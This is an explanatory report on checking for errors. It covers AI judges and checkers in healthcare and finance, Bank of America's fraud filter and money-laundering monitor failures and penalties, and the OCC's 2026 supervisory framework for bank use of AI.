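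The reminder is easy to add and worth including, but about six in ten of the harmful choices remained. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of the sets, and some of the other sets included both safe and harmful answers. A hospital would miss this if it tested a checker only once on each case. The cases were multiple-choice and many were artificial, so the researchers warn against treating the percentages as the risk in a working hospital.

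### Models that grade other models

Companies and researchers increasingly use one language model to grade another's output, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The Penda study also used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, to grade the visits with the physicians' instructions. The models' ratings matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other. But treatment errors fell by 19% to 22% with the tool according to the models' ratings, compared with 12.7% according to the physicians'.

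Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because clinicians with the tool had been writing notes that satisfied a similar model. Another possible explanation is that the models graded more consistently, since erratic grading tends to hide real differences. The study does not establish which explanation is right. A company that relied on the models alone would have reported the larger number.

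*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that such judges often agreed moderately to strongly with human experts when researchers compared the two, though agreement varied a lot by task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies, of which 13 involved no human experts and the other 36 had a median of only three. In 36 of the 49 studies, researchers did not test for bias, such as a tendency to prefer longer answers or answers from a related model.

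OpenAI's GPT models served as judges in 36 of the 49 studies, and 27 of those used no other company's models as judges. Li and colleagues argue that models in the same family tend to miss the same errors because they learn from the same data, so a GPT judge will give high marks to GPT-written text containing those errors. They recommend choosing a judge from a different developer than the model being judged and, for riskier uses, a panel of judges from several developers.

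A model from a different developer may still share a weakness common to all language models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models were near chance at noticing what a clinical note leaves out, which suggests this is one such weakness. If an AI scribe dropped a patient's allergy, a panel of five models that saw only the finished note would probably all miss it and judge the note fine.

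### Planted errors in financial documents

People and models can miss different errors, which is a reason to use both. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, including research reports, contracts and regulatory filings. The researchers planted 4,123 errors, ranging from impossible dates to a growth figure in the text that contradicted a later table. A reviewer had to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

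The score, known as F1, combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. GPT-4o did best among the models with 48.3%, and people scored 63.6%. GPT-4o tended to report too many errors and people too few, most clearly when the errors required financial reasoning. GPT-4o found 57% of these and people found 44%, but 85% of the reasoning errors that people reported were real, compared with 28% for GPT-4o. It once flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a report about the first quarter of 2025.

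Some of GPT-4o's false alarms were real errors that it had mislabelled, such as a wrong unit that it classed as a formatting mistake, so the test slightly understates how well it found errors. On the other hand, GPT-4o had written the planted errors itself, before people checked them, which may have raised its score. The models' scores also fell from about 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 words to 50,000, and a prospectus can be longer than that. All these models are now old, and the researchers ran the GPT tests in May 2025. Current models would very likely score higher, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much.

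A sensible way to combine the two would be to have the model list suspected errors and a person check them. The person would find errors they would have missed alone, but more of the alarms would be false than real. Over time the person might stop reading the list carefully, a problem that Penda had to solve with thresholds and coaching.

### When a second check is independent

The value of a second check depends on how many of the errors missed by the first check it catches. In the earlier example, doctors caught 60% of 10,000 serious errors and missed 4,000. Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises that its model also catches 60% of errors in a general test. If the model catches 60% of the errors doctors miss, 1,600 will remain. If it mostly catches errors that doctors would have noticed anyway, and only 20% of the errors they miss, 3,200 will remain.

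The model's check at Penda is partly independent of the clinician. A clinical officer with four years of training and a model trained on a vast amount of medical text have different gaps in their knowledge, and the model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. But the model works from the clinician's entries, so it lacks anything the clinician never asked about or wrote down. In their audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues checked the notes against the recordings. This is more independent in this respect than checking the note alone, because the recording contains what the scribe left out. A transcript made by the scribe's own software would be a weaker source, since a misheard drug name would appear in both the transcript and the note.

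A copy of the same model is the least independent checker, even if it is instructed to be strict. A model from a different developer is better, but it was trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. A person has different weaknesses from the model, which is the reason for human review, but becomes less independent after seeing the model's answer, as did the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms.

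Buyers can test a checking model before relying on it by copying Penda's silent mode, which is easy to do. A hospital could run it for a few months without showing anyone its warnings, then count how many of the errors discovered by other means the model had flagged. That count would leave out errors nobody discovered, so people would also need to examine a random sample of the cases that both the clinician and the model had passed.

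## Two automated systems at Bank of America

Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, has paid heavy penalties over two automated systems. Neither is known to have used a language model. A fraud filter wrongly froze the accounts of people living on unemployment benefits, and a money-laundering monitor kept suspicious activity from reaching the bank's own investigators. The monitor followed fixed rules, and Crowley and Priamursky (2026) say in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that it is unclear whether any AI was involved. But regulators examined the bank's internal tests and published what managers had learned from them, information that outsiders seldom get about software in a hospital or a car.

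### The fraud filter on benefit cards

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states, including California and Michigan. Millions of people had lost their jobs in the pandemic, and Banking Exchange notes that criminals were claiming benefits too. Many cardholders reported transactions they had not made. A bank that receives such a report is supposed to investigate it and refund the money if somebody else took it.

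The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that protects bank customers, found that in the autumn of 2020 Bank of America replaced these investigations with an automated filter that checked for a simple set of warning signs. When the filter found them, the bank treated the cardholder as a fraudster, rejected the claim and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money and also lose access to the money still in the account.

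The bank had good reason to use some kind of filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that it received 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 were fraudulent, and that the filter flagged 90% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. The filter would flag 4,500 fraudulent claims and 9,500 honest ones, so about two in three frozen accounts would belong to honest people. If investigators had read the flagged claims before the bank froze any accounts, the filter would still have cut their reading from 100,000 claims to 14,000.

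In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined it another $125 million. The OCC's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Assesses $125 Million* faults the bank for failing to investigate claims adequately and for wrongly freezing cards, and says cardholders had no effective way to get these problems corrected. The bank had to pay people the money its filter had denied them and compensate them for the harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen, according to Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million for Pandemic Era Unemployment Benefit*. The OCC ended its order in June 2026, according to Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026).

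These errors led to a penalty in less than two years, probably because the people they hurt knew about them and complained. Money launderers, by contrast, have no reason to complain when their payments go through. The bank has admitted that its anti-money-laundering violations ran from at least January 2018 to July 2025, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026).

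### From alert to investigator

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through ordinary transactions until they look legitimate. American banks must watch for it and send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A report does not establish that the customer committed a crime.

Bank of America did its watching with software it had built itself, called Event Processor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities firms, described how it worked in a case against the bank's brokerage, the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026):

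1. Detection software, or sometimes an employee, flagged a potentially suspicious event.
2. Event Processor gathered related events into a group and gave the group a risk score in points.
3. If the score reached 20, the group became a case, and an investigator examined it for a possible report.
4. If the group had not become a case after 13 months, its oldest events "retired" without anyone investigating them, and the newer ones formed a new group.

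The risk weights, the points each kind of event earned, therefore mattered as much as the threshold. Legal 500 reports that the bank's tests repeatedly found high-risk factors that earned just one point. A customer who set off a one-point alert every three weeks would never have more than 19 points in a 13-month window, and could go on for ten years without an investigator seeing any of the alerts. If each alert had been worth three points, the customer would have become a case in about four months.

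For certain customers it classed as exempt, the bank gave zero points to some cash-machine activity and to structuring, according to Crowley and Priamursky. Structuring means splitting up cash transactions to stay below the size that triggers a report to the government. Lowering the threshold could not catch any of this activity, because it scored zero.

The monitor also had only limited coverage of deposits of money orders and similar instruments. FinCEN's main example is a pair of online car-auction companies that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. These fell into about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The groups often totalled just under $3,000, the amount at which a buyer of money orders has to show identification. The pattern matched a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illicit money and export them. The people buying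 the money orders seem to have known about the identification threshold, whereas hospital errors such as misheard drug names aren't deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

### False alarms against missed cases

Any monitoring system needs a threshold for raising an alert, and banks find it hard to choose one. A bank that investigated every odd payment would spend enormous sums checking honest customers, and its investigators would probably start skimming the alerts, as doctors do with drug warnings. Uber faced the same trade-off when it suppressed false alarms in a self-driving test car.

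In this invented example, a bank's monitor produces 100,000 groups of events a year. An investigation costs $600 and always reaches the right answer. If investigators looked at every group, they would find 7,600 that deserved a report.

| Threshold | Investigations | Reports filed | False alarms | Missed cases | Cost of each extra report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 3,600 | $1,500 |
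| 15 points | 20,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 1,600 | $3,000 |
| 10 points | 40,000 | 7,000 | 33,000 | 600 | $12,000 |
| None | 100,000 | 7,600 | 92,400 | 0 | $60,000 |

Lowering the cutoff catches more suspicious groups, but each extra report takes more work to find, because a good score ranks the most suspicious groups highest. Here 40% of the groups scoring 20 points or more warrant a report. This share, which banks call the yield, falls to 20% for groups scoring 15 to 19 and to 1% for groups scoring below 10. A bank might reasonably set the cutoff at 15 or 10.

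To choose where to set the line, a bank needs to know the yield just below the current one, which it can learn only by investigating a sample of the groups that the monitor passed over. A hospital would have to do much the same to learn what a checking model misses. Bank of America did this regularly, which made it more careful on this point than most users of language models seem to be.

### What the bank's tests found

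According to Legal 500, groups scoring just below 20 points had yields of 38% to 45%. At $600 an investigation, each extra report would have cost roughly $1,300 to $1,600.

In the same tests, the SEC found that groups below the line sometimes had higher yields than groups at or above it. In those instances the score ranked customers in the wrong order, and the bank could have improved its results without hiring anyone. A shortage of staff can explain why a bank leaves cases uninvestigated, but not why it passes over groups with higher yields. For example, if investigators had dropped 1,000 cases with a yield of 30% and taken up 1,000 lower-scoring groups with a yield of 40%, the same staff would have filed 100 more reports with the same amount of work.

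Tests showed high yields below the threshold from at least April 2020, but the bank kept it at 20 until December 2023. FinCEN found that the bank had originally set the number by "stakeholder judgment". Merrill settled with the SEC for $7.5 million without admitting the SEC's findings. The bank told Private Banker International that it maintained "rigorous anti-money laundering practices" and continually improved its systems. In its later settlement with FinCEN, the bank admitted wilful violations, though wilfulness in a civil case is a lower standard than criminal intent.

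In 2021 the bank did recalibrate the monitor, which lowered the risk weights overall and sent fewer groups to investigators. According to Legal 500, the bank framed the exercise around "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. For most of the period the bank had no objective limit on how many cases it could miss, so it is unclear how it judged whether a loss was permissible.

Then in 2023 the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the monitor. The second test found that the monitor was "working as intended". There can be good reasons to repeat a test, such as a badly drawn sample. But if a faulty system has a 20% chance of passing a test, it has a 36% chance of passing at least one of two, so an organisation that repeats only the tests whose results it dislikes will get many false passes. Managers who had lived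 for years with a known fault and seen no consequences had a strong temptation to believe the new result, an example of the normalisation of deviance.

After the bank finally lowered the threshold, it reviewed earlier activity and found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed. They covered almost $4 billion, or about $450,000 each on average. The $4 billion is probably part of the more than $5 billion in total that the bank failed to report on time.

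The OCC found that the bank mishandled 18% to 44% of suspicious activity, but two articles that the same law firm published on the same day disagree about how. Crowley and Priamursky write that from 2019 to 2023 the bank never escalated that share of the activity its system captured. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) says the bank filed no report on that share of potentially suspicious activity, partly because the system opened no case and partly because there were too few investigators for the cases it did open. The difference matters because activity that nobody investigated may have been harmless.

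The range could also be the share of uninvestigated groups that warranted a report, since it resembles the 38% to 45% in FinCEN's order, but neither article presents it that way. The FinCEN figure is safer to use because the SEC's order describes the same kind of test and result.

### People who overruled the monitor, or stood in for it

The monitor sometimes worked, but people set its findings aside. By 2022 one of the car-auction companies had been the subject of more than 100 money-laundering cases. Compliance staff recommended closing its accounts, partly because the bank could not work out where the company's money came from. Human review depends on the power to reject, and the compliance staff could only recommend. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling the company "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. FinCEN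 said that closer monitoring or limits on the customer's services could also have been enough, but the money orders kept coming for two more years.

Crowley and Priamursky also report that once an analyst at the bank had cleared an alert as a false alarm, software automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. They don't say which alerts this covered. Since the software held and released payments, it was more likely screening them for sanctions breaches than running Event Processor.

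The rule saves a lot of tedious work, because the same harmless customer can set off the same alert every week, and it doesn't raise the average error rate. If analysts wrongly clear one alert in a hundred and the system reuses each clearance equally often, about 1% of the released payments will be errors. But those errors will all come from the few customers whom an analyst misjudged, and each of them can send payment after payment without another review. Before the rule, such a customer would have had to get past a fresh review by an analyst every time. To limit this risk, the bank could have put an expiry date on each clearance or randomly re-checked a few of the released payments, and still kept most of the saving.

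The police and other banks were also doing some of the monitor's work. For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with a subpoena, an inquiry from law enforcement or some other outside event. FinCEN concluded that the bank had in effect outsourced much of its detection, according to International Business Times Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*. The bank could have used these inquiries to test its monitor. Each one named a customer whom somebody else found suspicious, so the bank only had to check whether its software had already opened a case. This test would also have been more independent than the bank's sampling, which covered only activity that the software had flagged.

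### The cost of 750 investigators

The bank expected the lower threshold to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 investigations a month for each new employee, or one per working day. Assuming each employee costs $150,000 a year, the new staff would cost about $112 million a year, or about $590 per investigation.

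Banks have long complained about this burden. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) puts the work at 21.41 staff hours for every report filed, more than ten times FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. The institute lobbies for banks, but even the midpoint of the two figures would be a serious expense for a bank that files hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

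It is also uncertain how much the extra investigations would have found. If the review that turned up 8,900 missed reports covered one year's worth of the new cases, about one investigation in 22 would have led to a report, at a cost of about $12,600 per report. That is far below the yield just under the old threshold, as expected, because a much lower threshold takes in weaker cases. If the review covered only part of a year, the yield was higher. The bank's strongest argument for caution would have been for lowering the threshold a little and stopping where the yield fell off, but it didn't lower the threshold at all for more than three years.

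FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. Using the assumed salary gives a similar estimate of about $675 million over the six years from 2018 to 2023. On 13 October 2026 FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion. The OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards that sum, leaving $450 million to pay under FinCEN's order, according to Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). A separate sanctions settlement added $11.6 million.

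The penalty was larger than the estimated saving, but it came years later and was never certain. On these rough figures, a bank that put its chance of such a penalty below about 56% would have expected to save money. There is no published evidence that anyone at Bank of America made this calculation. A manager looking only at the budget would see the saving without making it, because the cost of investigators appears there every year, unlike the penalty.

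Lowering the threshold also achieves little unless the bank hires people to investigate the extra alerts. Crowley and Priamursky report that in 2024, the year after the change, 200,000 system-generated alerts were waiting with no investigator assigned. If each needed its own investigation, the backlog equalled about a year of the extra work the bank had forecast. That December, the OCC (2024) ordered the bank to fix its monitoring, staffing and training, and more than a year later it found that the bank was still failing to escalate alerts.

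### The bank's reply

The bank said in a statement, quoted in KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), "Financial crime compliance is serious, and we are responsible for getting it right." It said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to work on financial crime, and that it was far along with the fixes regulators wanted. A spokesperson said the bank files hundreds of thousands of suspicious activity reports each year, according to The Straits Times' *US fines Bank of America US$1.2b for anti-money laundering violations*.

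If the bank files 300,000 reports a year, the 8,900 it missed amount to about 3% of one year's total, or less if they built up over several years. A manager could truthfully have said that the bank filed at least 97% of the reports it should have.

But the 8,900 reports cover only what the bank found by lowering the threshold. They can't include activity that scored zero, and they probably include little of what the monitor barely covered, such as the money orders. Like a count of complaints, this method misses the errors that are hardest to detect. The threshold was also not the only fault, since many transactions typical of Chinese money-laundering networks went through after the bank had lowered it.

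It is also unclear how much harm the missed reports caused. International Business Times UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) notes that the sums describe suspicious activity, which may or may not have been criminal. Nobody has shown how many of the 8,900 reports would have led the police to anything.

### A tolerance the bank could have defended

The bank's sampling showed that about 40% of the groups just below the line deserved a report. If only 2% had, each extra report would have cost nearly $30,000, and the bank could have argued honestly that spending the money on better detection would catch more launderers, though regulators might have disagreed.

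To be defensible, a bank's tolerance for missed cases also has to be set before its staffing plan. A bank can decide which cases it must not miss, set the weights and the threshold accordingly, and then hire enough people. Or it can adjust the threshold until its existing staff can keep up, and treat whatever falls below it as permissible to miss. The 2021 recalibration looks like the second approach. Both approaches might occasionally produce the same numbers, but only a bank that took the first would notice when it had too few staff.

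Like a hospital, a bank that applied the manager's rule would count only its own losses. Laundering mostly harms the victims of the crimes behind the money, and the bank earns fees on the accounts, so under that rule it would nearly always choose to investigate less. That is why the law requires banks to report suspicious activity, and why the executive who pays for the investigators shouldn't also decide how many misses are acceptable.

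The right threshold also depends on what an alert triggers. In the money-laundering monitor, a false alarm took a day of an investigator's time, and the customer might never have known. In the card programme, a false alarm could leave an unemployed person without money for rent. A bank weighing the harm to everyone would accept many false alarms in the monitor and very few automatic freezes. Bank of America instead accepted few false alarms in the monitor and many automatic freezes, and both choices reduced the number of investigators it needed.

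Regulators have not specified how low the yield below the line must be. The SEC reasoned that sampling gave Merrill "reason to suspect" that certain groups below the line would lead to reports, and that Merrill therefore had to file them. Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to any group with a yield above zero, so no threshold would be lawful. The SEC surely didn't mean that, since it gave the bank credit for lowering its threshold and didn't ask the bank to abolish it. But it didn't state in its order whether a yield of 10% or 5% would have been low enough to leave alone.

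## Language models in banks and the examiners' framework of 2026

Bank of America's fraud filter and money-laundering monitor followed fixed rules, so regulators could later identify the weights and the threshold that had failed. Banks now use language models for related work, and nobody can look inside a language model and find the rule behind a wrong answer. Chatbots tell customers about their accounts. Other models summarise documents for credit memos, the files a bank uses to decide whether to lend, or help judge which money-laundering alerts are false alarms. Employees also use language models to draft text and write code. The OCC included all these uses among the examples it gave its examiners in November 2026. A table in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists most of them.

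### Few errors on the public record

It is unclear how far banks have gone in adopting language models. In December 2025 the OCC reported that some banks were using sophisticated AI to improve lending decisions, detect fraud in real time and personalise their services, according to RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). Much of that may not involve language models. Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain told Bloomberg that AI was still experimental at most financial firms and had been introduced only "in very narrow areas". Even so, HSBC is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will shrink its middle and back offices, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Middle offices usually include risk and compliance staff, so some of those jobs probably involve checking.

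Banks can misjudge what a bot can take over. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed job cuts it had tied to a voice bot, though the reversal doesn't show how often the bot gave callers wrong answers.

There is little public evidence of customers losing money because of a bank's language model, but this does not show that such losses are rare. Examiners discuss a bank's faults with the bank in private. Outsiders learned what Bank of America's own tests had found only because the case ended in a $1.2 billion penalty. A customer who acts on a wrong answer may never discover that it was wrong, and a bank that refunds a fee has little reason to announce it. Errors in credit files are even harder to see. If a summary leaves out an applicant's second income and the bank refuses the loan, the applicant will probably never see the summary. If Mehta is right, narrow use may also explain part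 of the lack of evidence.

The OCC warned in 2023 that generative AI, which produces text and other content, could give "inaccurate responses that appear credible", according to Fox Business' *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*.

### The rules that left language models out

Banks have long checked their statistical models through model risk management, in which people who did not build a model test it before the bank relies on it and keep testing it afterwards. The OCC and the Federal Reserve set out their expectations for this testing in 2011. For a model that predicts which borrowers will default, a validator first examines whether the method suits the purpose and later compares the predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 6% did, the bank knows that it has a problem and how large the problem is.

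A chatbot is harder to validate in this way. It produces sentences instead of a number, it may answer the same question differently another time, and no later event shows whether each sentence was right. Often another company built the underlying model and can change it.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new guidance, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI consists of agents, programs that can take actions, such as making a payment, without a person starting each one. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

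The exclusion made sense because a rule written for default predictions would have fitted chatbots badly. A commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed with dropping the old framework for language models but saw a danger in putting nothing in its place. Without waiting for new guidance, examiners were discussing AI in every bank examination by June, a person familiar with the matter told The Daily Record (2026). They asked about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches", which let a bank shut a system down at once.

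The April text may also leave out some older systems, because its definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. That exclusion could apply to a monitor like Bank of America's, whose original threshold rested on "stakeholder judgment". The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on systems for detecting money laundering, which said sound risk management is important however a bank classifies such a system, according to IBM's *The evolution of OCC expectations for model risk management*. Banks still need monitors because the law requires them to report suspicious activity, but the change affects how banks test those monitors.

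### Six pillars and four tiers

The OCC addressed the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term comes from an executive order. AI researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people, but the OCC (2026) uses it for everything federal agencies previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the result.

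The OCC sorts 16 subjects into six groups, which it calls pillars:

- Purpose: the actions the bank permits the system to take.
- Risk: the consequences if an output or action is wrong.
- Control: safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions, including human approval and data security.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience: how the bank detects a failure, contains it and repairs the damage while it keeps operating.
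- Assurance: the tests, records and audits that provide evidence that the controls still work.

It also describes four tiers of risk. The examples in the table are illustrations, and the OCC sets no scoring formula or fixed list of controls for each tier.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and partly or wholly on its own; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or money | Autonomous payments, instant credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
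| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers, decisions on money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General coding help, employees' questions |

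A payment bot that follows simple rules can rank above a sophisticated drafting tool because the tier depends on the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. Suppose the bot makes 50,000 payments a day, averaging $800, and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Each day it sends out five wrong payments worth $4,000 in total, and the bank has to ask the recipients to return the money. A drafting tool might make errors 500 times as often, in one draft in 20, and do little harm as long as an employee reads the drafts. The same product can also fall in different tiers depending on its use. A coding assistant is in tier 4 when it answers general questions and in tier 2 when it changes a bank's internal code or access to its data.

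Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, similarly said in 2024 that the dangers of weak controls rise steeply as a bank moves from using AI as a source of information to using it as a co-pilot and then as an agent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the ability to explain an output among the factors a bank may weigh. The error rate is not on the list, which is probably wise, because a bank that could lower a tool's tier by reporting a low error rate would have an incentive to choose a lenient counting rule. In the audit of three AI scribes, the share of the same notes counted as faulty ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the rule.

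A weakness of the tiers is that some of them depend on human review working. A tool that summarises documents for credit memos is in tier 3 because a person has to approve its output. If that person stops reading the summaries, the tool in effect shapes lending decisions unsupervised, but the bank's paperwork will still list it as tier 3.

### Why a click is not oversight

The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors a running system and can intervene. Both need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system is doing, according to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*.

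A person who approves everything catches no errors, and the approval may even do harm by creating a record that somebody checked. Accounts of the framework differ on how firmly the OCC makes this point. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight, while the National Law Review writes that such a process "will not necessarily" provide it. The softer version is probably closer to the original, because most of the framework describes what banks "may" or "could" do.

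Even a conscientious reviewer can start approving decisions without checking them when there are too many. An employee who has to approve 400 decisions on money-laundering alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. According to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC recognises that high-volume approvals are among the things that may undermine oversight.

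An examiner can check the bank's records for signs that a reviewer is approving the model's decisions without reading them. If the model gets 1% of alerts wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, 4,000 decisions should produce about 24 rejections. If the reviewer has rejected none, either the model is much better than the bank believes or the reviewer isn't reading. Planting known errors among the alerts, as Yin and colleagues propose, would show which explanation is right.

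Meeting the OCC's conditions doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch most errors. The 20 doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients had the expertise and authority to change them, but each planted error got past at least 13 of them.

### A chatbot and an overdraft fee

The OCC mentions invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Suppose a bank charges $35 for each overdraft, but its chatbot wrongly tells a customer that overdrafts under $50 are free. The customer lets a $20 payment overdraw the account and is charged $35.

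The OCC's closest example to the chatbot is customer communications, which is in tier 2. If the chatbot could also refund fees or move money, it would be nearer to tier 1. If it only drafted answers that an employee had to approve, the bank could argue for tier 3.

The bank could have prevented the error when it defined the chatbot's purpose. The OCC suggests stating a system's limits in terms that can be tested, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The bank could test a rule such as "Gives fees only from the current fee schedule and passes all other fee questions to an employee", but not one as vague as "Helps customers with their accounts". It could enforce the first rule by having ordinary software insert the fee so that the model never writes it. If the bank had not approved the chatbot for fee questions at all, even a correct answer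 might count as a control failure, which is sensible because the next answer might be wrong.

Once the chatbot is in use, the error is easy to miss because the chatbot still replies quickly and politely. Suppose it handles 2 million conversations a month, of which 30,000 concern overdrafts, and it misstates the fee in 2% of those. That makes 600 wrong answers a month, or 0.03% of all conversations. If staff read 500 conversations chosen at random each month, they have about a 14% chance of seeing any of the errors. If they read 500 conversations about overdrafts, they should see about ten. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC wants monitoring to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and this is a good reason to sample by topic.

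After discovering the error, the bank should stop the chatbot from answering fee questions and send those customers to an employee or a fixed page. It also needs to find out when the errors began. If they followed an update by the model's supplier, the bank's contract should have required advance notice, but the bank remains accountable to its regulator either way. Hsu wanted AI suppliers to carry more of this responsibility, and suggested dividing it the way cloud-computing companies do with their customers.

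The bank then has to put the accounts right. According to The Legal 500, the steps the OCC describes are to identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have somebody independent verify that the work is complete. Suppose the error lasted four months, so there were 2,400 wrong answers, and 900 of the customers who received them went on to pay an average of $70 in fees they had expected to avoid. The bank would:

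1. Search its logs for every conversation about overdrafts since the error began, and compare each answer with the fee schedule.
2. Match the customers who got a wrong answer with those who later paid a fee.
3. Refund the $63,000, and look for further losses, such as a rent payment that failed because the fee had emptied the account.
4. Have a separate team recheck a sample of the conversations that the first search had passed as correct.

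Using the chatbot's own model for the search would be a mistake, since that model might again fail to detect that the rule was invented. The bank also needs to have kept the logs.

If a bank waited for complaints and one affected customer in 20 complained, it would refund 45 people a total of $3,150 and keep nearly $60,000 that it should have returned. The search for affected customers might well cost more than the refunds, so a manager who counted only the bank's own losses would not order it.

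### What an examiner can do

The framework creates no requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it even to assess themselves. An examiner who finds weak controls may raise the concern, but departing from the framework is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. Under standards that took effect two days before the framework came out, such a finding requires an actual violation of the law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring.

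The laws beneath the framework do bind banks. In the overdraft case, the false statement could violate the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, whether a person or a chatbot made it. But the $63,000 would hardly threaten a large bank's finances, so an examiner who noticed the untested chatbot before it misled anyone might be unable to demand a correction. The examiner would have stronger grounds once customers had lost money. The counterargument is that examiners often get results by asking questions, and a bank that knows what they will ask has a reason to prepare. Mayer Brown already advises banks on writing the OCC's suggestions into their contracts with AI suppliers.

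### Checks along the chain in Europe, existing rules in Britain

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the European Union, has been pressing national supervisors on the same subject. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, told Bloomberg that people should check AI results such as credit assessments. She wants them to do this at many points in a long chain of AI processes, not only at the end, The Business Times reports.

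Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. Suppose a loan application passes through five AI steps, such as reading the payslips, adding up income and summarising the file, and each step goes wrong 2% of the time. About 9.6% of files will contain an error. One reviewer at the end who catches 60% of them leaves 3.8% of files wrong. Five reviewers, one after each step, who each catch 60% of the errors at that step leave 3.9%, so the bank would pay for five checks without reducing errors any further.

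The case for Merkeviciute's approach is that reviewers should catch more errors by checking intermediate steps. Someone comparing a payslip with the figure taken from it can see a mistake that they could not see in a finished summary. If those reviewers catch 80% of the errors, only 2% of files stay wrong. But the checks use up much of the time that AI was supposed to save, which is a problem for banks that have already promised job cuts.

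Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks can already automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree but should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Merkeviciute worries about false alarms in fraud detection, like those that froze the accounts of unemployed Bank of America customers. They were describing a supervisor's priorities in an interview, and a bank can't be fined for falling short of them. However, the EBA's rules also apply to American and Asian banks operating in Europe, so a large American bank may have to satisfy both the EBA and the OCC.

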